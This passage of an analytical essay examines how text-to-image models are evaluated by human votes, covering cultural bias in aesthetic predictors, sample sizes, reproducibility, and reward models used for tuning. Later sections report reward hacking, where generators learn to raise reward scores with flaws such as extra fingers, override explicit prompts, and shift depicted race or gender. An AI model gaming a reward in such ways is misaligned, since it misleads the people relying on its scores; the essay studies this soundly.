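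The museum results don't cleanly separate culture from medium. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor may simply give higher scores to flat, figurative pictures than to photographs of objects. The Greek and Roman department had the museum's lowest median score, although its art is a major part of the western tradition. The results for modern painters are harder to explain this way, because Cortès and Picasso both painted on flat surfaces. There the predictor seems to score realism higher, and no abstract painting out of 4,968 reached 6.

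The scores used to train the predictor came mostly from English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts. The predictor's preferences are consistent with this, but that doesn't prove the raters caused them. To show that, someone would have to train the same program on another group's scores and see what changed. Either way, a developer who filters images at a score of 6.5 discards nearly all of Picasso's work, probably without intending to.

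### Krea's argument against averaged taste

Krea argues that because tastes differ, pooling many people's aesthetic preferences produces a compromise that pleases nobody. It accepts pooling for more objective matters, such as anatomy and legible text, where more data from more people helps.

Whether the compromise wins depends on how tastes are distributed. Suppose people choose among vivid, moderate and muted versions of the same picture, and always prefer the version closest to their ideal. If 60% want vivid colours and 40% want muted ones, the vivid version beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, so the pooled result reflects only the majority's taste.

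Now suppose 45% of people want vivid colours, 45% want muted ones and 10% want something moderate. The moderate version beats the vivid one with 55% of the vote, because everyone who wants muted or moderate colours chooses it. It beats the muted version by the same margin. The moderate version therefore leads the ranking by about 35 Elo points, although 90% of people would prefer one of the others. Krea warns about this outcome, and it can happen even when every vote is honest and careful.

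The moderate version is still a sensible choice if the people who want vivid or muted colours mildly like it, but a bad one if they find it bland. Pairwise votes can't distinguish these cases because they don't record how much anyone likes the winner. Asking raters afterwards whether they would use the picture would help.

Hopkins and colleagues found that raters agreed more about whether an image followed the prompt than about whether it was appealing, which gives some support to Krea's distinction between taste and objective matters. They recommend that models be reliable where experts agree and easy to steer where they don't. But the boundary isn't always clear, since a stretched hand is a defect in a passport photograph and may be deliberate in a surrealist poster. Even judging anatomy can require particular knowledge, because a rater unfamiliar with people of short stature might mark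 an accurate picture of one as badly proportioned.

One can also reasonably reply to Krea that every product needs a default, because a model given the prompt "a dog in a park" has to choose some lighting and colours. If the company knows nothing about the user, the look that most people prefer is a reasonable guess. Replacing the public's votes with a team's judgement doesn't remove the problem, because the team's taste is just as partial and reflects fewer people. Krea's in-house raters and the Google staff who judge pictures of themselves are useful for the reasons they were chosen, but nobody chose them to represent users. The LAION predictor shows the risk of other developers adopting a small group's taste as if it were a neutral standard.

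An opinionated model has the advantage that its bias toward a particular look is explicit. People who dislike that look can choose another model if several are available. That argument is much weaker for a generator built into a phone or an office program, where most people will use whatever is there.

### Personal scores, group scores and style controls

The obvious way to serve different tastes is to learn each user's. If someone picks the version that suits their taste 80% of the time, the majority of five votes will correctly show whether they prefer vivid or muted colours in 94% of cases. But people have many other preferences, and the same person may want vivid colours in pictures of food and muted ones in portraits. That is presumably why Midjourney's first version of personalisation required at least 200 ratings or likes. The Community Scorers needed a similar number, and their performance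 levelled off at around 300.

Goree and colleagues report that general aesthetic scores suit some users much better than others, and that personalising the scores makes those differences larger. Personalisation also doesn't tell a developer which model to release, since the developer still has to combine many personal rankings into one decision. But it does let the developer ask how many users would find at least one setting they like, which is a better question than which single setting wins the most votes.

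Another option is to publish separate scores for different groups, such as countries or age bands. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups' win rates, an evaluator needs about 1,570 independent comparisons from each. The chosen groups may also not match how preferences divide. If 65% of younger raters and 55% of older ones prefer A to B, both groups' scores put A first, which hides the 40% of people who prefer B. It is better to look for clusters in the votes first and then find out who is in them.

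Evaluators can also report how divided the raters were on each picture. In a study of photo rendering styles, Plohotnuk, Panshin and colleagues (2025) collected judgements from 25 different people for every pair of images, which is enough to distinguish a 24–1 result from a 13–12 one. A majority vote among three raters would often record both as a win. Pairs that split the raters evenly are useful for finding out what people disagree about, but they are poor evidence of which model is better.

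Style controls let users state their preferences, through a slider or a phrase such as "muted colours, flat light". Evaluators can then test whether the model follows them. This is a question of prompt alignment, so people are likely to agree on it more than they agree on appeal. Suppose 40% of viewers prefer model B for its muted colours and the rest prefer model A for its vivid ones. If A can produce both on request, the 40% lose little when B is no longer available.

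This works only for preferences that people can put into words. A user may know that a portrait looks wrong without realising that the skin is too smooth, and so never ask for pores. Many users will also leave every control untouched and get only the default output.

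## Would a repeated study give the same result?

Since tastes differ, a second panel of raters may judge the same two models differently. How much the result could change also depends on what the second study repeats. It can show new raters the old images, generate new images from the old prompts, or start again with new prompts.

### What papers leave out

Anyone who wants to repeat a study needs to know how the original team ran it, and papers often omit this. Otani and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on text-to-image generation, mostly from computer-vision conferences between 2017 and 2022. Only 20 included a human evaluation, and many of those gave few details about it:

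| Detail | Papers giving it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Number of samples judged | 18 |
| Number of raters | 11 |
| Instructions to raters | 5 |
| Number of ratings per sample | 4 |
| Payment | 3 |
| Screening of raters | 2 |
| Inter-rater agreement | 0 |

A score for 100 images could rest on 100 opinions or on 1,000, and readers of 16 of the 20 papers can't tell which.

Two later audits cover neighbouring fields. *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 89 papers on video generation. Of the 45 that did not rely on automatic measures alone, two checked agreement and nine showed the rating interface. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 on generating long texts. About 77% gave the number of raters and 46% reported agreement, but none had calculated in advance how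 many judgements it needed. More than half gave at most seven of the 20 details the audit looked for, even though partial mentions counted.

The 46% comes from a different field, so it doesn't show that image research has improved. Some recent image studies do report agreement, including Albuquerque and colleagues' work on variety, so a new audit would no longer find zero. Significance tests may still be rare. *Evaluation in Neural Style Transfer* (2024), a review of software that repaints pictures in another style, found that user studies mostly reported raw preference rates without testing for significance.

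### Changing the wording or the raters

Otani and colleagues tested how much a study's set-up affects its results. Raters scored 200 captioned pictures, 100 of them photographs and 100 from Stable Diffusion, on a scale of 1 to 5. One version of the task asked about quality in general terms. The other asked whether the picture looked real or AI-generated, and described each answer more precisely. With the second version, Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for fidelity and from 0.07 to 0.26 for alignment.

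The second version of the fidelity question was also narrower, so clearer wording may not explain the whole gain. Whether a picture looks real depends less on taste than whether it is good. Evaluators of visual appeal have less room to narrow their question, because one precise enough to produce agreement may no longer be about appeal.

The team then kept the second version and changed who could take part. The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks:

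| Raters admitted | Alpha for fidelity | Median time per task | Fidelity score, Stable Diffusion | Fidelity score, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced workers | 0.11 | 12 seconds | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Experienced, in an English-speaking country | 0.39 | 16 seconds | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| As above, and passed a short test | 0.37 | 20 seconds | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| "Masters", Amazon's label for good workers | 0.53 | 25 seconds | 2.65 | 4.58 |

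The first group had the lowest agreement and worked fastest, which suggests inattention. Its members had each completed more than 5,000 tasks with at least 99% approved, so a good record on the site did little to ensure consistent ratings.

All four groups scored the photographs higher, but the gap was twice as large among the Masters (1.93 points) as in the first group (0.97). The scores 3.81 and 2.65 describe the same images, but a reader who found them in separate papers would conclude that the model with the lower score was much worse. This was a small pilot, with three ratings per picture. Two years later, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko* that no one had yet systematically measured the effect of prompt sets, human annotations and the rating task.

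One team repeated its own study with different people. *PrefGen* (2025) presents a method for fitting generated images to a user's taste. After an evaluation by experts, the team recruited 50 people on another paid-task site, Prolific, for 900 comparisons. They also preferred the new method, by larger margins, choosing it in 97% of comparisons with one rival and more than 88% with each of the others. The repeat supports the finding that the new method is preferred more than it supports the size of the lead, and leads this large are the easiest to reproduce.

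### How to read an agreement score

Alpha depends on the images as well as on the raters. For numerical scores it is roughly

$$\alpha \approx \frac{V_{\text{images}}}{V_{\text{images}} + V_{\text{raters}}}$$

where $V_{\text{images}}$ is the variance of the images' true average scores, and $V_{\text{raters}}$ is the variance between raters looking at the same image. If both are 1, alpha is 0.5. If the same raters then judge images that are closer in quality, so that $V_{\text{images}}$ is only 0.25, alpha falls to 0.2 although nobody has become less careful.

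Agreement was much lower on DrawBench's prompts than on COCO captions. Alpha fell from 0.41 to 0.13 for fidelity and from 0.48 to 0.19 for alignment. Otani and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of DrawBench, which contains long texts, rare words and misspellings. But the COCO test also included real photographs, which most raters scored highly, and the DrawBench test had none. Without them the images were probably closer in quality, which may help to explain the lower agreement. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found a similar drop in kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, from 0.57 and 0.58 on two sets of captions to 0.33 on a third set of prompts.

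A low alpha doesn't make a ranking of models unreliable, because individual disagreements largely average out over many images. On DrawBench, Stable Diffusion's lead in alignment was statistically clear despite the alpha of 0.19. The score of any single image is much less trustworthy. If *k* people rate an image, the reliability of their average is about

$$\frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}$$

Three raters give a reliability of 0.68 when alpha is 0.41, but only 0.31 when alpha is 0.13. At the lower alpha, it would take 15 raters to reach about 0.69. The International Telecommunication Union also suggests 15, according to *Q-Eval-100K* (2025), which describes a collection of rated images and videos. The paper calls that number impractical. The collection used at least three raters per item in the training set and 12 in the test set, and still cost about $150,000.

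Alpha can be low because raters are careless, because their tastes differ, or because they understand a vague question in different ways. Repeating some images helps detect the careless raters. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) did this with three evaluators, who gave the same answer in eight of nine repeats. Nine repeats are far too few to measure consistency, because the true rate of matching answers could be anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%.

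If raters are consistent with themselves but not with one another, better instructions are the next thing to try. Zhang and colleagues found that untrained raters did poorly mainly because they interpreted the criteria in their own ways. After training with examples, these raters agreed with those from a paid platform. Disagreement that remains after good instructions is more likely to reflect differences in taste. Otani and colleagues collected 60 ratings for each of 26 images that they expected to divide people. The scores for some images clustered around several different values.

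Training can also make raters agree more than ordinary viewers would. In *KnowVis* (2026), three raters scored each image for quality, aesthetics and overall satisfaction. Alpha was 0.72, and all three gave the same score in 57% of cases. But they had studied the same examples and passed a test against reference ratings, so the public may not share their standard.

### How many votes are enough?

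Suppose the true win rate differs from 50% by δ, so that δ is 0.05 for a win rate of 55%. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the standard approximation for the number of votes needed:

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{\text{power}})^2}{4\delta^2}$$

Here α is the significance level, not Krippendorff's alpha. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84, so the formula becomes 1.96/δ². For 90% power, it becomes 2.63/δ².

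| True win rate | Lead in Elo points | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 200 | 260 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 | 1,050 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 | 26,300 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. The figure of 780 counts only independent votes that pick a winner, so if a fifth of the raters call a tie, the study needs about 980 votes.

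A study that is too small is also likely to overstate any difference it finds. With 200 votes and a true win rate of 55%, a study has only about a 29% chance of a significant result. The observed win rate must reach about 57% to be significant, so every study of this size that finds a significant lead overstates it. A repeat will usually show a smaller lead, and often not a significant one. Lee also warns against treating a failure to find a difference as proof that two models are equal.

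### Why 2,500 votes can be worth 560

Votes on the same pair of images are not independent. If model A's picture of a fox has a broken leg, most raters will choose B's, and the tenth vote on that fox adds little to the first nine. If there are *N* votes in total and *m* votes per prompt, the equivalent number of independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between two votes on the same prompt. Two evenly matched models would have a ρ of about 0.3 if A's image got 77% of the votes on half the prompts and 23% on the other half.

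Google collected 2,500 ratings for each pairing on DrawBench's 200 prompts, or 12.5 per prompt. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 between ratings of the same prompt, they are equivalent to 2,500/(1 + 11.5 × 0.3), or about 560 independent votes. Adding raters would barely help, because 200 prompts can never yield the equivalent of more than 200/0.3, or about 670 votes. The same 2,500 ratings spread over GenAI-Bench's 1,600 prompts would be equivalent to about 2,140.

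The 0.3 is an illustration, and Google's true figure may be higher or lower. Lee's analysis of Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of votes on generated images, suggests that strong preferences within a prompt are common. Of 5,016 comparisons between two models on one prompt, only 14.2% were within ten points of an even split. But in a public arena for text models, Lee found that clustering by prompt made almost no difference, because visitors rarely typed the same prompt.

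Clustering matters most when the second study uses new prompts. With a ρ of 0.3, two studies that show the same DrawBench images to new raters should agree to within about 2.3 percentage points 95% of the time. If the second study uses 200 new prompts of the same kind, the range widens to about 5.9 points. On the 170 prompts of DALL·E 3 Eval, Imagen 3 beat DALL·E 3 by 53.7% to 46.3%, which is 3.7 points above an even split. The margin of error would be 2 points if the 2,500 votes were independent. Because of clustering, they may be equivalent to only about 490 independent votes, which would raise the margin to 4.4 points, more than Imagen 3's lead over an even split.

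Otani and colleagues tested how the number of prompts affects the ranking of models by repeatedly drawing random subsets from 1,000 COCO captions. They report that ranking their four models consistently took more than 100 prompts, but elsewhere in the paper they give the figure as more than 500 samples. My guess is that the larger figure counts images, since 100 prompts, each with four generated images and one photograph, make 500. Models with closer scores than theirs would need more prompts.

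Votes by the same person are also related. Each of Google's raters cast about 50 votes, so even a correlation of 0.05 between one person's votes would make the 2,500 votes equivalent to about 725 independent ones.

### A partial repeat of Google's study

The December 2024 update to *Imagen 3* makes it possible to see how much some results moved. Pairings between older rivals, such as DALL·E 3 and Midjourney v6, have exactly the same percentages as before, so Google apparently reused those votes. Pairings with the original Imagen 3, which the update calls 3-001, have new percentages. These are its win rates on GenAI-Bench:

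| Question | Opponent | First result | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | DALL·E 3 | 60.0% | 57.3% |
| Overall preference | Midjourney v6 | 58.0% | 59.0% |
| Prompt alignment | DALL·E 3 | 59.4% | 56.1% |
| Prompt alignment | Midjourney v6 | 59.1% | 55.5% |
| Visual appeal | DALL·E 3 | 61.9% | 66.5% |
| Visual appeal | Midjourney v6 | 48.4% | 48.7% |

The winner stayed the same in all six cases, but the percentages moved by 2.6 points on average. If every figure came from 2,500 independent votes, the average change should be only a little over one point. The extra movement could come from different raters, newly generated images, or a change in the model behind the label. Whatever the cause, the usual margin of error would have understated how much the percentages moved.

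The original Imagen 3's overall preference rating fell much further, from 1,098 to 1,053. Ratings average 1,000 in both rounds, so the drop mostly reflects the addition of stronger models.

### What nobody can rerun

A company can replace the model behind a public service without changing the service's name, so a team that sends the same prompts a year later may be testing a different model. The name "Imagen 3", for example, covers at least two versions. Models with public weights, such as the Stable Diffusion version that Otani and colleagues used, don't have this problem as long as someone keeps a copy.

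Some products rewrite the user's prompt before the generator receives it, as DALL·E 3 does. If a company improves the rewriting, the images change even if the user's prompt and the generator stay the same. A tester who can't see the rewritten prompt can't tell whether the rewriting or the generator changed.

Releasing a study's images, as DALL·E 3's developers did, makes the study much easier to repeat. Without them, a second team has to generate new images and can't tell whether a different result comes from the images or the raters.

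It is harder to recruit the same kind of workers again. Otani and colleagues chose workers labelled "Masters" for their main study, but note that only Mechanical Turk has this label and that its criteria are unclear. Workers also join and leave, and some use software to finish tasks faster. The researchers saw many submissions that seemed automated.

Raters' standards probably change too. Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 3.09 out of 5 for fidelity on COCO captions, and people used to the images of 2026 might well score it lower. Otani and colleagues preferred scores to side-by-side votes partly because votes depend on a baseline model that soon goes out of date. But scores from different years can be compared only if raters apply the same standards.

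Evaluators can check for such drift by including a fixed set of old images in every study, as long as some are mediocre. In the screening experiment, changing the group of raters moved the photographs' average score by at most 0.46 points and Stable Diffusion's by up to 1.16. A team that relied only on photographs for this check would have missed most of the change.

### Why close competition makes this worse

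In September 2026 Artificial Analysis rated the top two image models six Elo points apart, which predicts that the higher-rated model wins 50.9% of the time. Detecting a lead that small with 80% power takes about 26,000 independent votes. Raters also declare more ties when models are close. In Lee's data on text models, the median tie rate was 11% overall and 21% among close pairs.

Zhang and colleagues roughly halved the number of judgements in their video study, without changing the final ranking, by using the models' current scores to decide which pairs still needed votes. This saves votes mainly on pairs where one model is clearly better. For two closely matched models, Lee shows that if the evidence is spread across many kinds of prompt, no way of dividing a fixed number of votes among those kinds helps much.

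More votes also don't remove a constant error. Suppose the choice of raters, image size or settings favours one model by two points. This doesn't change the winner if the model's true win rate is 58%, but if it is 49%, the model will appear to win with 51%, and a larger study will only make people more confident in the wrong winner. Most of the changes in Google's percentages were larger than two points. For closely matched models, agreement between studies with different raters and prompts is better evidence than one very large study.

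### What a report should disclose

Otani and colleagues offer a reporting template that fits in a short table. It covers the number of prompts, raters and ratings per image, the rating scale, how the team recruited, screened and paid people, the instructions and interface, and alpha. Evaluators of current models should add each model's exact version and date, the settings and seeds, and any rewritten prompts they can obtain. Mei and colleagues accept that a team may put speed first, but show that one paragraph can hold most of the essentials.

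Several recent reports give some of the details needed to judge whether a repeated study would give the same result. *Imagen 3* gives the exact questions, the number of ratings and raters, and the limits on each rater's share of the ratings. *KnowVis* rightly reports how often raters agreed before their disagreements went to review, since settling those first would make agreement look higher than it was.

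In *Alchemist*, Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025) tested whether further training on a small set of excellent pictures improves a generator. They used 128 prompts to choose checkpoints and 500 others for the final test. Three experts judged each pair of images, and the team took the majority verdict and tested the results for statistical significance. They documented the interface and released the trained models, so others can regenerate the images.

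Startsev and colleagues found no significant change in prompt alignment for most models and inferred that the gains in appeal had not reduced it. But a test with 500 verdicts would fail to detect a true win rate of 47% about three times in four, so alignment may still have fallen slightly.

The fullest release is from a video study, *WorldJen* (2026), which includes the code, prompts, questionnaires, all 420 generated videos and 2,696 anonymised votes. An image study could publish the same material in much smaller files. If a company releases only one thing, the images with their individual votes would be the most useful, because others could recalculate the win rates, measure the clustering and look for groups of raters who disagree. Once the company has replaced the model, those images are also the only way to show new raters the same comparison.

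## What happens when models are built to win the votes?

Published votes let other researchers check a study, but developers can also train generators on them. A generator trained on past votes will usually win more new ones. It is harder to tell whether its pictures are better, because the generator may have learned what voters overlook as well as what they like.

### From votes to a reward model

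To train a reward model, developers need pairs of images in which people have already picked a winner. The model gives each image a score, *r*. Training adjusts the model to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible across all the pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $r_w$ is the score of the chosen image and $r_l$ the score of the rejected one. The function σ turns the gap between them into a predicted chance that people choose the first image. If the scores are 2 and 1, the predicted chance is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the chance is 27% and the loss is 1.31. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a score for each image instead of a rating for each generator. A gap of one point equals about 174 Elo points.

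ImageReward and PickScore, both from 2023, are two of the best-known early examples. ImageReward's collection of pairs came from annotators, and PickScore's came from visitors to a web app who typed their own prompts. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, count 137,000 pairs in the first and 584,000 in the second. Most of the images in such collections came from Stable Diffusion and its variants, so the resulting scores may be less reliable for newer generators.

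Ma and colleagues gathered their own collection of 1.17 million comparisons covering 1.08 million images, including about 58,000 photographs. Annotators first had to match the verdicts of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Nine to 19 people then judged each pair, except pairs taken from Midjourney users' own choices. Their instructions were to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics as well as the match with the prompt. They averaged 9.6 and 5.7 seconds in two published examples, and the fastest took under a second.

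The resulting model, HPSv3, predicted 76.9% of the choices in its own test set, compared with 65.6% for PickScore. When Ma and colleagues used it to rank 11 generators, its ranking had a 0.94 correlation with the human one. A model that gets nearly one pair in four wrong can still rank generators well because many of its errors cancel out over thousands of images.

### Why a training score is a poor test

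The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate several images and keep the one with the highest score. Ma and colleagues did this over several rounds, each time starting from the previous winner. When they used PickScore, the colours became excessively saturated. But Shen and colleagues had concluded that PickScore tends to avoid vivid colours, so the side effects may depend on the generator.

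Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring images more likely. If four images score 8, 9, 9 and 12, only the fourth beats the average of 9.5, so the generator learns to make more images like it. This can continue for thousands of prompts without anyone looking at the images.

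The score then stops being an independent test, because training also rewards the reward model's mistakes. Suppose each score is the sum of an image's real quality and an error, which vary independently among the candidate images and follow bell curves with variances $V_q$ and $V_e$. If the selected images score Δ points above average, the expected gain in quality is

$$\Delta \times \frac{V_q}{V_q + V_e}$$

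If the two variances are equal, only half of the gain is real. Reinforcement learning can do worse, because the generator may drift towards kinds of picture that nobody voted on, where the errors could be much larger.

Grading the generator with a different reward model is only a partly independent check when the two models share training data. HPSv3's training set had about 1.5 million pairs, and 47% of them came from the collections used for PickScore (350,000), ImageReward (120,000) and HPSv2 (250,000). When HPSv3 grades a generator tuned on PickScore, its scores therefore partly reflect the same votes that shaped the generator.

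New votes from people are a much better test, since people don't share all of a program's mistakes. But the new voters may share the earlier voters' biases, such as the preference for attractive faces, which the generator has learned to satisfy. The new votes behind Ban and colleagues' headline result, for example, came from an arena, as did the votes that trained their reward model.

### Asking for an unattractive picture

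Users usually ask for images that most people would like, so it is hard to tell whether a tuned model is following the request or popular taste. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) separated the two by asking for images that most people would dislike. They had a language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, rewrite 300 COCO captions to include two to four traits that a rating guide describes as bad, such as blur, darkness, discordance or sadness.

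Ten generators each made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. The same Qwen model then judged which image fitted the rewritten prompt better, and the generator succeeded if it was the second. The researchers also had HPSv3 score both images against the original caption. A low score for the second image, and a large drop from the first, suggest that the generator really did abandon the conventional look:

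| Generator | HPSv3 score, rewritten prompt | Change from ordinary image |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 9.07 | −3.17 |
| DanceFlux (Flux Dev tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP) | 12.78 | −1.11 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 4.44 | −4.04 |
| Playground v2.5 | 7.13 | −4.17 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 6.54 | −5.18 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | 10.68 | −2.78 |
| Nano Banana | 2.74 | −9.35 |

DanceFlux barely changed its pictures when the prompt was rewritten. In about 64% of cases, its second image fitted the new prompt no better than its first, a significantly higher failure rate than Flux Dev's. Playground v2.5 also succeeded significantly less often than Stable Diffusion XL. The model tuned on PickScore, however, did not do significantly worse than its base model (p = 0.57). Its pictures looked more conventional, but they changed in the requested direction about as often.

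Guo and colleagues then gave reward models both images and the rewritten prompt, and checked which image got the higher score. The right answer was Qwen's choice, and they left out ties:

| Scoring model | Accuracy | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 38% | 0.39 |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% | 0.53 |
| MPS | 71% | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 76% | 0.71 |
| PickScore | 85% | 0.71 |
| CLIP, not trained on preferences | 91% | 0.81 |
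| BLIP, not trained on preferences | 97% | 0.89 |

HPSv3 usually gave the higher score to the conventional image that ignored the request. Guo and colleagues attribute this to its training data. Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 only on annotated pairs with more than 95% confidence in the verdict, which removes careless votes but also the pairs that would reveal unusual tastes.

### How far the test shapes the result

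The claim that reward models penalize such images is too broad. It fits HPSv3 well, but PickScore's accuracy matched that of GPT-5-Chat, a general-purpose model that scored 85% on the same test. The accuracies also need careful reading, because the published figures for most of the models imply that the unusual image was the right answer in about nine pairs out of ten. A program that always chose it, whatever the prompt, would score about 90%. The area under the curve, on which guessing scores 0.5, corrects for this imbalance. CLIP and BLIP still do better on that measure, though the correction relies heavily on the few pairs in which the conventional image was right.

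The same Qwen model wrote the prompts and judged the results, which could favour images that suit its own way of describing things. Human judges agreed well with the model (kappa of 0.80), so this probably isn't a serious problem.

The prompts are a bigger limitation. They come from the bad end of a rating scale, combine several faults, and sometimes include extra ones that Qwen added. One asks for poor lighting, missing background detail and noise in the same picture, whereas a photographer who wants motion blur would ask only for that. The experiment shows that a heavily tuned model can override an explicit request, but it doesn't show how often this happens to users.

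Some comparisons between generators are also better evidence of the effect of tuning than others. DanceFlux and Flux Dev differ mainly in the extra tuning, so that pair is good evidence. Playground's developers trained their model from scratch, so it differs from Stable Diffusion XL in much more than its tuning.

A test with faces is more convincing because the edits were meant to change only the expression. Guo and colleagues generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, afraid or sad. When the prompt described anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face higher than the happy one only 19% of the time. It scored the matching face higher 32% of the time for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so 96% of the time for anger, 79% for fear and 95% for sadness.

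The generators showed a similar pattern on 30 neutral prompts with an emotion inserted. BLIP scored Flux Dev at 0.51 and DanceFlux at 0.27 for how well the face showed anger, but DanceFlux scored higher on happiness, at 0.61 to Flux Dev's 0.50. This result doesn't depend on using Qwen as the judge or on putting several faults into one prompt.

The tests on real art are harder to interpret. HPSv3 scored 2,928 deliberately blurred, grainy or otherwise unconventional photographs an average of 5.9 points lower than clean generated versions of the same scenes, even though the prompt specified the unconventional style. But one image in each pair was a photograph and the other was generated, so style may not explain the whole gap.

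About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, which would have put them tenth of 12 on its leaderboard of image generators. Guo and colleagues argue that the paintings' content can't explain the low score, since BLIP matched them to their captions almost perfectly. But BLIP is a different model, so its result doesn't show that HPSv3 could recognize the content.

A conference poster by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) compares two models on prompts about subjects such as war, pollution and censorship. DanceFlux made polished pictures, while Flux Krea, a model tuned to one company's taste, kept more of the prompts' criticism. HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's picture higher in all 20 pairs, but it was not an independent test, because DanceFlux had been trained on HPSv2.1, an earlier model in the same series.

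Guo and colleagues accept that a product may follow majority taste by default, but they argue that a user's explicit request should override that default. This argument is persuasive, and the success of Nano Banana suggests that a model can make attractive pictures by default and ugly ones on request. Guo and colleagues also worry about "reversed alignment", in which people get used to the polished look and stop asking for anything different. The experiments didn't study users, so they don't test this prediction.

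### Changes nobody asked for

Tuning can also change details the prompt doesn't specify. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three fast generators. The researchers kept each generator fixed and repeatedly adjusted a picture's starting noise to raise its score from a reward model. Ideally, this would improve the lighting or reduce defects without changing the person in the picture.

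One set of prompts named the person's race and gender, as in "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". A separate program checked images made before and after the adjustment for sexual content. When the adjustment targeted PickScore, the share of images the program flagged rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of visible skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

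A second set of prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor", left race and gender open. The researchers searched for starting noise that produced a person from a particular group, then raised the image's score and classified the person again. When they raised the HPS score, 89% of the people initially classified as Asian, Black or Latino were then classified as White, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. The large majority of people initially classified as White were still classified as White.

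The large differences between reward models suggest that the target mattered. People in the other groups were also more likely to keep their original classification when the researchers lowered the score instead of raising it. Both results make it less likely that almost any further change would have returned the generators to their usual output, as might have happened if the search had forced them to make people they rarely produce.

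The classifier may also have introduced errors. It used CLIP to compare each picture with average faces from a photographic database, so a change in lighting or style could have affected the result. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the direction of the shift.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored sets of existing images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest on average, even when the prompt used a word such as "dishonest". For occupations, the reward models tended to give higher scores to images showing the gender that holds most of those jobs in US statistics. The images also differed in small ways, such as earrings or background, but the preference appeared in all three collections.

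This makes it less likely that the shifts came only from the search for noise. But the study doesn't show how much a generator changes when developers retrain it on these scores. The direction of a shift can also depend on the reward model. Optimising for ImageReward turned more than 39% of women into men, according to the classifier, whereas Mannering and colleagues' smaller test with HPSv2.1 mostly turned men into women.

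### Krea's answer to reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. For example, Krea's model produced plausible-looking images with extra fingers, which a hurried voter might also have approved.

Lee and colleagues responded by training the generator on four scores at once. The main one is a general aesthetic score, learned from pairwise choices with the same kind of loss as HPSv3. The second measures how well the image meets a list of requirements drawn from its prompt, and the third rates the lettering. The fourth comes from their detector of structural faults. A beautiful portrait of someone with six fingers on one hand can still do well on the first score, but it loses points on the fourth.

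They also considered having a vision-language model compare two images and pick the better one. Such a judge can reason more about the images, but it is slower, and the order of the images may affect its choice. Scoring each image separately avoids the order problem, but they chose it mainly because it gave the best balance of cost and quality.

Krea had a different problem in an earlier stage, which trained the generator directly on pairs of images without a reward model. This method makes the chosen image more likely relative to the rejected one, which can happen even when both become less likely. If the chance of generating the chosen image halves and that of the rejected image falls to a tenth of what it was, the chosen one becomes five times as likely relative to the other. The training loss improves, although the generator has drifted away from both images. Lee and colleagues changed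 the loss to limit this drift, which had been causing the fine-grained artifacts.

These countermeasures are sensible, but Lee and colleagues don't report how many malformed images remained. The fault detector also makes errors, and a generator could learn to produce faults that the detector misses, so people still have to check the images.

### Can an AI judge check the votes?

A general-purpose AI model could in principle check every image for faults that voters overlook. Parthasarathy and colleagues tested five multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. The best, GPT-4o, had a correlation of 0.46 with human overall ratings and a kappa of 0.18. Two groups of people, AI researchers and college students, agreed with each other more closely, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.88 and kappas of 0.34 to 0.70 across the different questions. The researchers concluded that multimodal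 models align well with people on the overall choice, but in their figures GPT-4o matched human ratings about as well as PickScore did, and much less well than a second group of people did.

They then tested single skills with yes-or-no questions, on which guessing gives about 50%:

| Task | Human evaluator | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best specially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the body anatomically possible? | 78% | 52% | 52% | 58% |
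| Is the image in the named style? | 79% | 62% | 60% | 82% |
| Are the objects placed as described? | 99% | 75% | 71% | 91% |

The general models did about as well as chance on anatomy. They often rejected energetic but possible poses, such as someone kicking a football. Asking them to estimate the joint angles first didn't help, although the estimates were reasonable. Special training largely solved the style and placement tasks but not the anatomy task.

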